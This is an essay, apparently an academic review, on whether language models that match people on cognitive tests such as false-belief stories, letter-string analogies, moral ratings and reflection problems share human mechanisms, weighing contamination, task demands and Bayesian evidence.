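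Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more human-like. It would help with a false-belief story, where most adults give the published answer. But a model that recognises Wason's card problem may give the textbook solution instead of the wrong answer most people give. Papers also often report averages for each condition without people's answers to each item, so a model could have learned a paper's contents well and still lack the information to match people item by item. This may be why Gemini's ability to name a paper in CogGym had no significant relationship with how well it matched that paper's participants.

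### Answers that are probable sentences

Because language models learn by predicting text, they may favour an answer that is a likely sentence even when likelihood is irrelevant. In a 2024 paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when they were improbable strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

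McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate message fits the coded letters, and the second measures how probable the message is as text. If the model decoded perfectly, only the correct message would fit, and the second term would make no difference. But suppose its decoding is slightly uncertain, so that "their names were chanted" fits the letters only 9 times as well as "their names were changed". If the version with "changed" is 50 times as probable in ordinary text, the model will favour it by 50 to 9. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.

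GPT-4 also did much better on common versions of the cipher. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common online, but less than 3% with any other shift. Someone who can undo a shift of 13 can almost certainly undo a shift of 12, so a few messages are enough to test whether a person understands the cipher. The same test would be misleading for GPT-4, because success with one shift doesn't show that it can decode the others.

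OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better but showed the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported that its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. When it formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words, it got nearly every one right, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, the rarer task. Current models are considerably stronger, so these percentages don't describe them. If they reach 100% on both probable and improbable messages, the length of their reasoning could still reveal a difference.

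A model may pass a psychological test without the ability it was built to measure if the correct answer is also the most likely way for the story to continue. Kosinski partly controlled for this by using the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often in a story and then swapping them. Researchers can also correct for how probable each answer is without the story, as Lampinen and colleagues did for syllogisms.

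### Answers that depend on familiar wording

Schröder and colleagues reworded the 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models for the same ratings ten times. They warned in the instructions that surprising words were not errors.

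The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The table gives average ratings for two of the scenarios.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
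| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

Rewording a scenario changed people's average rating of it by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B's average rating changed by 1.18 points. Centaur, which is based on Llama 3.1 70B and trained on human choices, changed its average rating by 1.25 points, so that training made little difference here.

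The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios were not strong evidence of human-like moral judgment. People rated all 30 scenarios as clearly good or clearly bad, with average ratings at least 1.96 points from zero. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. Rewording moved most of the averages closer to zero, which makes a high correlation harder for any model to achieve. The drop in correlation therefore exaggerates the effect of wording, but the individual ratings show that the models, especially GPT-4o-mini, often missed the change in meaning.

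None of these models is current, and stronger ones may well answer correctly that shaving someone isn't an insult. The problem for test validity remains, because a match on familiar scenarios did not predict the failures on slightly different ones.

### Controls that make a pass informative

Tests of language models should at least use new items that differ from published ones in structure as well as in names and objects. Researchers may also need to keep some of these items private. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of alterations, partly because a model could learn to pass those alterations without learning to reason about beliefs.

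A matched foil is a version of an item on which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. A model that assumes characters are always mistaken will fail Kosinski's true-belief stories, and a model biased towards saying that a speaker doesn't know the truth will fail the stories in which the speaker seems to know it. Items about outdated photographs instead test whether success depends on an ability specific to minds. A model that does equally well on these and on false-belief stories may be using one general ability for both, so its success on the belief stories is weaker evidence of a specific one.

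Testing one ability with several tasks makes it less likely that a single shortcut explains every success, provided the tasks have different weaknesses, as stories and games do. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two kinds of false-belief task across 11 models, and took this as a sign that one ability drives both. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tasks would probably rise together over such a range. A correlation among models of similar general ability would be better evidence that the tasks measure the same ability.

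People should also take every altered item, with the same instructions and information as the model. If they fail an item as often as the model does, the item may be confusing, and the model's failure is weak evidence about its theory of mind. If nearly all of them pass and the model does too, its result can at least be compared with known human answers.

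## Does failing a test, or doing far better than people, count against a model?

A model that answers differently from people doesn't necessarily work in a different way. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) states the common view that similar behaviour doesn't imply shared mechanisms, but divergent behaviour does imply distinct ones. The paper's own experiment is a good place to start examining the second claim.

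### Jam as a luxury and jam as a staple

Sun and colleagues took their predictions from a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues. According to the theory, a shopper first categorises a purchase as a treat or as something practical, based on similar purchases in the past. The category then changes how much attention the shopper pays to quality and to price. The shopper buys the better of two jams if

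α_Q × (difference in quality) > α_P × (difference in price)

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. Suppose the better jam scores 10 points higher for quality and costs $3 more, and α_P is 1. If the shopper thinks of jam as a luxury and α_Q is 0.4, the extra quality is worth 4 and they buy the better jam. If they think of it as a staple and α_Q is 0.2, the extra quality is worth only 2 and they buy the cheaper one.

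The researchers gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product. Some prompts included a treat cue, such as having just earned a small reward, and others included a practical cue, such as having no special reason to buy. Every model chose premium products more often with the treat cues, and the average model more than twice as often. In this respect, the models behaved as the theory predicts people will.

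The theory also predicts that a treat cue makes choices less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues tested this by slightly varying the prices and descriptions, using ten models and five types of cue. Both predicted changes appeared in 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue, close to the 25% expected if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random. One appeared without the other in 62%, and both went the wrong way in 12%. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models' decision mechanisms differ from people's.

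But no people took part in the study. The predictions came from the theory and from earlier experiments with related cues, so the mismatch is between the models' results and the theory's predictions about people. People given the same prompts might also have departed from the theory. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and testing a matched group of people would remove it.

### Competence and performance

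Even with a matched group, a difference in answers would show only that something differs in the process leading from the prompt to the response. One of the five cues more or less told the model how to think about the purchase. With that cue, all four Qwen3 models in the study showed both predicted changes when they wrote out their reasoning first, but not all of them did when, with the same parameters, they answered directly.

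Since the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. A student who can add may still get an addition problem wrong if it is written in a language they barely read. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines, asking when their strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial.

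A difference between a model and people therefore counts against a shared mechanism only if the test's demands, beyond the ability it is meant to measure, are the same for both. This is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which demands affect a language model's performance. Researchers have argued at length about whether letter-string analogies meet this condition.

### Letter-string analogies

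*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students on analogy problems made of letters. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people work out that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet and answer i j k m. GPT-3 did better overall, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times the students'. Its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.7 across types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training.

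Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data. They shuffled the alphabet to begin x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and made letters move two places instead of one. For example, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a. The 121 students did about as well as on the original problems, but GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem.

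Hodel and West didn't think a comparison with people could settle whether GPT-3 reasons. They pointed out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, yet nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They used the students only to check that the altered problems were fair.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and GPT models on analogy problems that used 28 partly shuffled alphabets and some made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet was altered, most steeply with symbols. Everyone did badly on the hardest problems, where people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

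### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To work out how far a letter has moved, a solver has to find its position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were bad at this. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

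Webb and colleagues then let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote programs that looked up the positions of the letters, and its accuracy no longer differed significantly from people's (p = 0.92). GPT-4 alone had scored 21.7%. The version with code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement came from running code. GPT-4 improved much less when it wrote out its reasoning without code.

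The comparison between people and GPT-4 with code used few problems, because the researchers scored the model's long answers by hand. Error counts in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply imply that GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 67%. It failed all 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence. However, 16 of those 20 answers followed another rule that fitted the example, and people often make the same kind of error.

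Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation because one can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet, and because GPT-4 could always name the next letter in their checks. This is a good reply for problems in which letters move one place, but a weaker one when they move two. Their checks also used less thoroughly shuffled alphabets and an older version of GPT-4.

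Lewis and Mitchell's experiments with digit matrices give a better reason to doubt that counting explains everything. In these problems, the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. When the empty cell could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. The problems have no shuffled list to count through, and in a simple check GPT-4 located the empty cell nine times out of nine. Perhaps a network trained to continue text is better at completing the end of a pattern than the middle. That would be another incidental demand, but it needs its own test. Webb and colleagues' explanation of the letter-string failures is persuasive because accuracy rose when they removed the suspected obstacle.

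So GPT-4's failure with a shuffled alphabet didn't show that it couldn't work out a rule from an example and apply it elsewhere. It is less clear that the result supports the original claim, which was about GPT-3, because Webb and colleagues gave only GPT-4 the ability to run code.

It also doesn't make either model a good account of how people solve these problems. Webb and colleagues themselves note that people can work with a shuffled alphabet without writing a program. A cognitive model of the whole task has to explain how they do this. A reason for a model's failure can defend the claim that the model has an ability, but the model's answers are still a wrong prediction of people's answers.

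### Demands that affect models unequally

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the idea of task demands from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. Months before infants can say a word, they look towards the object it names when they hear it, so a test that requires speech would underestimate what they know.

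Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding versions of four tests on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the more demanding version of the grammar test, they asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap was smaller for larger models in every test except the one that used reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers.

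For digit matrices, part of this pattern could come from guessing. A weak model will sometimes pick the right printed option by luck, but it will almost never write the correct digits by luck. That alone would produce a larger gap in weak models than in strong ones. The grammar result doesn't have this problem, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right in both versions, but its statistical support is weaker (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank also saw the gap in a single model during training, where evidence of ability appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

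A test can place different demands on people and models even when the instructions are identical. Lampinen, who led the study of content effects in reasoning, has criticised comparisons on difficult nested sentences in which people received training before the grammar test and models received none. A model might fail under those conditions because it lacks the grammatical ability or because the prompt didn't make the task clear. Putting practice items and their answers in the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. The researcher then has to decide how much practice is fair, because a model could also learn a shortcut from the examples.

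### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated the shuffled-alphabet test with 1,200 problems per model. For comparison, people in Webb and colleagues' experiment scored 51.5% on the problems with steps of two.

| | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99% | 97% |
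| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and the problems came from one alphabet in a public benchmark, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, a weakness that looked fundamental in 2023 has disappeared in at least one model, though it remains in others released around the same time. Generalizing from GPT-3's failure to all language models would have proved wrong within three years.

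GPT-5.4 still doesn't match people on this test. It now beats them by about 46 percentage points on the harder problems.

### When models stop making human errors

Suppose a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much is the camera? The answer is 20 cents, but many people say 40 cents, which would make the potato alone cost $1.40. Psychologists call a set of such problems a cognitive reflection test, because solving them usually means resisting the first answer that comes to mind.

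For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new problems of this type and gave them to people and a series of OpenAI models. The table's first three columns show their results. The last column shows how well each set of percentages would predict people's answers if a model assigned those probabilities to the three kinds of answer on every problem.

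| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 1.39 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% | infinite |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |

GPT-4's figure is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the answer that most people choose. GPT-3, which seemed human-like, also does worse than treating the three kinds of answer as equally likely, because it made the same mistakes as people but far more often.

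The smallest models gave the intuitive answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they didn't understand the question. The rate then rose to about 80% in the GPT-3 family and dropped to zero with GPT-4. It passed the human rate of 55% both on the way up and on the way down, so a researcher who tested enough models would probably find one with a human-like error rate, but that match would be weak evidence of human-like reasoning.

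Yax and colleagues found the same progression in a 2024 study, which they summarise in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* Older models gave senseless answers, intermediate ones made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Few models came close to people's rates of correct and intuitive answers. The problems people found hardest weren't always the hardest for the models. This difference is more informative than a difference in overall accuracy because it doesn't depend on how able the model is.

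Psych-201 showed that post-training can make models less human-like, but this doesn't fully explain the change here. According to Webb and colleagues, the version of GPT-3 that made the intuitive errors had already been trained on human feedback.

### Can a model without human errors explain human reasoning?

GPT-4 is a poor model of how people answer these problems, though it might still share part of their process. People's errors may come from haste, poor memory or lack of interest rather than from how they reason, and a system that reasoned the same way without those limits would make fewer errors. Doing better than people therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons differently, but it removes the main evidence that it reasons similarly, which was shared errors. Giving the right answers isn't enough to make GPT-4 useful as a theory, because a line of algebra also gives them.

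An obvious fix is to limit the model's memory or knowledge where it exceeds people's. Researchers have suggested this for models that are unusually good at predicting words, because they fit human reading times worse. Critics of Centaur object that it can recall far longer strings of digits than people can. If such advantages cause the mismatch, limiting them should restore the human pattern.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran a simple version of this test. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the text as a notepad, so they told ChatGPT to give only the shortest possible answer. With GPT-4, accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10% of answers. About five in six of its errors were intuitive, similar to the roughly nine in ten among people. But GPT-4 still made far fewer errors than people, so preventing it from writing out its reasoning clearly didn't make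 it perform like a typical human participant.

Extra capacity didn't have a consistent effect in the product-choice experiment. Two of the four Qwen3 models became more sensitive to the cues when they wrote out their reasoning, and the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. On some theories, people are sensitive to context because their attention or computation is limited. If the same limits caused this sensitivity in language models, more capable models should be less sensitive, but they aren't reliably so. Probably no single limit would make a language model err like a person across tasks.

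Whether a limit is a fair repair depends mostly on how researchers choose it. Suppose they weaken GPT-4's memory little by little until it solves 38% of the reflection problems. Almost any kind of damage would lower the score to 38% at some point, so this match would not be evidence that the model thinks like people. A much better method is to set the limit using a separate test of human memory, keep it fixed, and then predict the reasoning results. The limited model should make the intuitive error about 55% of the time, do worse on the problems people find harder, and improve under the same conditions as people, such as having more time.

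The researcher should also put the same limit on a different solver. If a simple algebra program with a human-sized memory made the same errors, the result would be good evidence that memory limits cause people's mistakes but would give no particular reason to prefer the language model.

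## If the match is real, what follows about how the model works?

Suppose a language model has passed every check so far. Its effects are the same size as people's, it finds the same new items hard, and controls have ruled out the known shortcuts. A researcher might then argue:

1. If the model works as people do, it answers as they do.
2. It answers as they do.
3. Therefore, it works as they do.

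The argument that a model works as people do because it answers as they do is not deductively valid. Its premises could be true and its conclusion false, because the model might give those answers for some other reason. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Someone would make the same mistake by concluding that Rex is a cat because cats have four legs and so does Rex, who may be a dog.

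Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this reasoning in research that compares neural networks with people's behaviour and brain activity. These researchers often write as if any model whose results correlate with human data must do what humans do. That premise would make the argument valid, but it is false, and Guest and Martin doubt that anyone in the field would explicitly defend it. The reverse premise, that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data, is much more plausible, but the argument is invalid if it relies on that premise instead.

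Van Rooij and Guest call the broader mistake the success-to-truth inference, a term from the philosophy of science for treating a model's statistical success as proof that the model is true (*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026).

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You can't find out how one works by opening the other. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Ignoring it leads to bad analogies, such as concluding that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks tell the time and need winding.

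Some inferences of this form are good. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton, who points out that you can learn the melting point of a chemical element from one sample, but you can't learn the melting point of wax in general from one piece. This is because we already know that an element is uniform and that waxes are mixtures of different substances. When two people give the same answers, we also know that they have similar brains and grew up in roughly similar ways, so it is reasonable to think they reached those answers similarly. A person and a language model have much less in common, so the experiment has to supply more of the evidence.

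A digital clock with a quartz crystal and a clockwork one with a pendulum both count regular oscillations and convert the count into a time. In Marr's terms, they have much the same algorithm but different implementations. A sundial also tells the time, but it doesn't count anything. So a language model could share an algorithm with people even though it has no neurons, but giving the same answers as people isn't enough to show that it does.

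Anyone who says that a model works as people do has to say at which level the two are alike. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from functional models, which only reproduce a system's outputs, to structural models, which are also built like the system. No model is completely structural, and the paper cites Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.

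### Borrowed explanations

Da Pelo and colleagues are mainly concerned with what they and some earlier critics call the ascription fallacy, which is "conflating human-level behavioural performance with human-like computational mechanisms" and then explaining the machine's answers with the theories used to explain people's.

GPT-3 showed the framing effect in Binz and Schulz's study, as people do. According to a well-known theory, people choose differently under the two wordings partly because a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. GPT-3's answers alone don't establish that the same explanation applies to it. It might instead have learned from text how people tend to respond to each wording, or what psychologists have written about the effect. Da Pelo and colleagues mainly criticize Centaur, which was trained to match human choices and was therefore likely to agree with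 them whatever its mechanism.

*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists "alignment as explanation" among six fallacies. Most of the others concern replacing human participants with models, such as assuming that a model represents the average person. Lin supports using language models as simulators and even as cognitive models, provided researchers check the results against human data.

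### Tide tables

Van Rooij and Guest take another example from the philosopher Robert Cummins. People could predict the tides long before anyone explained them by the gravitational pull of the Moon, and sailors still use tables that list the height of the tide by date and time. The tables are accurate, but nobody thinks they explain the tides. If engineers deepened a harbour, its table would become inaccurate and couldn't be used to work out the new heights, whereas a physical theory could help.

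A language model could not store a table of a person's most likely next choice at the two slot machines after every possible history. Each pull has four possible results (left or right, win or lose), so ten pulls have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and a hundred pulls have about 10⁶⁰. A model that predicts choices well after long and varied histories must therefore have learned some regularities. But it could have learned regularities in people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat whatever has just won, without learning the process that produces them.

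Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) divide connectionism, the tradition of explaining intelligence by the interaction of many simple units, into an older and a newer period, split at around 2010. They quote James McClelland, a leading connectionist of the older period, who wrote in 2009 that a good fit never shows that a model provides the true explanation. The newer researchers they quote make prediction the goal of the science, or say that understanding a phenomenon means first of all being able to predict all the explainable variance in the data. By that last standard, an accurate enough tide table would count as understanding the tides in the harbours it covers, even though it doesn't explain what causes them.

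### How much should a match change your mind?

One reply is that science rarely reasons deductively. Almost any result that a theory predicts could have some other cause, so experiments could hardly ever support a theory if only valid deductions counted. Scientists routinely infer the best available explanation, and as Guest and Martin point out, that inference has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Replacing "therefore" with "this makes it more likely that" repairs the argument, and the question is then how much more likely the match makes the conclusion.

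Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | shared mechanism) / P(match | no shared mechanism)

Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that a model shares the relevant mechanism with people. If it does, you expect it to match them on some test with probability 0.9. This is less than 1 because incidental demands can make a model fail, as with the letter-string analogies. If it doesn't, you still expect a match with probability 0.6, because the model was trained on human text. The overall probability of a match is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, so a match should raise your belief in a shared mechanism to 0.18/0.66, or 27%. The table compares this with a harder test. All the numbers are invented.

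| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of a match with a shared mechanism | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a match with mere training on human text | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Belief after a match | 27% | 64% |
| Belief after a mismatch | 6% | 8% |

The strength of the evidence from a match depends on how many times more likely a model is to pass the test if it has the shared mechanism than if it doesn't. This ratio is 1.5 for the easier test and 7 for the harder one, so passing the harder test is much better evidence, even though a model with the shared mechanism is less likely to pass it.

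People who start with different beliefs will still disagree afterwards, but they can agree on how strong the evidence is. A sceptic who starts at 2% should move to 3% after the easier test and 12.5% after the harder one, while an enthusiast who starts at 50% should move to 60% and 87.5%. They can also argue about whether 0.1 is a fair estimate without first settling whether machines think.

The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with excusing every failure. Some image-recognition networks label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to its pixels too small for a person to notice. Guest and Martin observe that researchers seldom conclude from such errors that the network is unlike a person. They usually look for a fault in its training or design and propose a correction. They may be right to, but then a match can't count for much either. In any test, your belief after a success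 and your belief after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the belief you started with, so a success can't raise your belief unless a failure would have lowered it. In the easier test, you have a 66% chance of ending up at 27% and a 34% chance of ending up at 6%, which averages out at the 20% you started with.

Matches in many experiments aren't independent evidence of a shared mechanism, because training on human text could explain all of them. Ten independent results like the easier one would raise your belief in a shared mechanism from 20% to over 90%. But suppose a model trained on human text has already matched people in nine experiments, and you now expect it to match them in the tenth with a probability of 0.88 without a shared mechanism and 0.9 with one. The tenth match would then be almost no evidence for a shared mechanism. A large collection such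 as CogGym is therefore very good evidence of how broadly a model's answers match people's, but much weaker evidence of how the model works.

Controls help by making a match less likely under a particular rival explanation. The 0.1 for the harder test is an average over all explanations other than a shared mechanism. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the model has memorised results from similar experiments, which would give a match with probability 0.25, and a 60% chance that it uses some other regularity in text, which would give a match with probability 0.05. If new items with a different structure lower the 0.25 to 0.05, a match raises your belief in a shared mechanism to 78% instead of 64%.

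This calculation only covers explanations that someone has thought of. Guest and Martin raise a similar problem for inference to the best explanation, which works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They suspect that research comparing neural networks with brains may not have any yet. They also argue that probabilistic inference faces the same constraints as deductive inference. That is right in the sense that Bayes' rule can't correct a bad list of candidates or a careless estimate of 0.1. But using the rule makes the estimate explicit, so other researchers can challenge it with an experiment.

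### Severe tests

In 2000, the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler published a well-known criticism of using a close fit to data as support for a theory. A theory that could have fitted every plausible result gets no support from fitting the actual one. They therefore argued that a good fit is unpersuasive until you know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them were likely to happen.

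Among philosophers of science, Karl Popper similarly wanted theories to face tests they could easily fail, and Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. The harder test in the table is severe because models without the shared mechanism fail it 90% of the time, compared with only 40% for the easier test.

You can test the two clocks severely without opening them, by choosing a situation in which their mechanisms should produce different outputs. Comparing the clocks every hour for a day is not such a test, because both would show the right time with either mechanism. But if nobody winds either of them for a month, the clockwork one will stop.

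Many of the matches in earlier sections came from tests that were not severe in this sense, such as Schröder and colleagues' original moral scenarios. Kosinski made the false-belief test more severe by adding true-belief controls.

Flexibility is a particular problem for language models. A language model could presumably learn to imitate people who showed the reverse of the framing effect if it were trained on their text. Matching real people is therefore weak evidence for the model's design as a theory of the mind, because the design rules out so little. The researcher's choices add more flexibility. Suppose you run the harder test with ten versions of a prompt and report the best result. If the attempts are independent, a model without the shared mechanism has a 65% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a model with it is almost certain to have one. A reported match should then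 raise your belief in a shared mechanism from 20% to only 28%, about as much as the easier test did.

The best protection is a new experiment with matched foils, in which researchers commit to a prediction before collecting the human data. Such experiments are rare in this literature, partly because running a model on old experiments is much quicker.

### Is a language model "just" a word predictor?

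Some people would start close to zero instead of at 20%, on the grounds that a language model merely predicts the next word. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that this dismissal also needs justification. They call it "Justaism" because it describes a model as "just" something simple without specifying what the model lacks, and they credit the label to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

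Hussain and colleagues mainly argue that a simple training objective doesn't guarantee a simple system. Evolution favours organisms that leave more descendants, so one could call people "next-child producers" just as one calls language models next-word predictors, yet evolution produced human thought. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text. They also give a more specific reason to take language models seriously. People had reasons for writing most of the training text, and a network that represented those reasons could predict the text better, so training might favour something that resembles human goals. Most current models are also post-trained, so they have learned more than word prediction.

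Hussain and colleagues also criticise the objection that a language model is "just a machine". If cognition is defined as something only humans can have, the objection is logically sound but unhelpful. Biologists learned a lot by extending concepts such as self-awareness to other animals. Hussain and colleagues agree that people attribute thought to simple machines too readily, but add that people also have a long record of exaggerating how special humans are.

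These arguments are persuasive against anyone who thinks the training objective settles the question. Lin, for example, writes that language models "have no minds" and are statistical models that manipulate language. Being a statistical model that manipulates language doesn't show that something has no mind. Lin also gives other reasons, such as the models' lack of sensory experience and of any intention to communicate, and Hussain and colleagues explicitly exclude substantive arguments of this kind from their criticism.

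Hussain and colleagues' argument doesn't show that language models work as people do. They say they make no positive case for cognition in language models, and that their subject is cognition in general, whether or not it is human-like. Their comparison with evolution suggests caution about a shared mechanism. Natural selection produced people, octopuses and oak trees, so knowing what a process selects for tells you rather little about how the result will work. They do give a good reason not to rule out a shared mechanism from the start. But a match would be strong evidence for one only if it were unlikely otherwise, and they give no reason to think it would be.

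### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn from data?

A proof that training can't produce human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time would be a much stronger reason to think it very unlikely from the start that a model works like a human mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which may look like minds but are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one of its coherent capacities.

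The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can sample as many examples as they like of situations and of what people do in them, without errors or bias, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

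Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. If people might do two of ten possible things, a random choice is human-like 20% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a margin of ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method can often fail to find such a program, as long as the same limit applies to its chance of success.

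Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples of inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known efficient solution. Roughly, if Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could run it on the samples and see whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so such a method can't exist unless the widely believed but unproven conjecture that P and NP are different, or a close relative of it, is false.

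*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any data that an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes legal moves. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows that some data are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is among them.

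Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, you could replace "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and prove that machines can't learn to recognise those photographs, which they learned to do years ago. The same kind of substitution would imply that it is infeasible to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey. Networks learned ImageNet partly because their design suited the structure of natural images. A valid proof about human cognition would have to address the possibility that some design suits human behaviour equally well.

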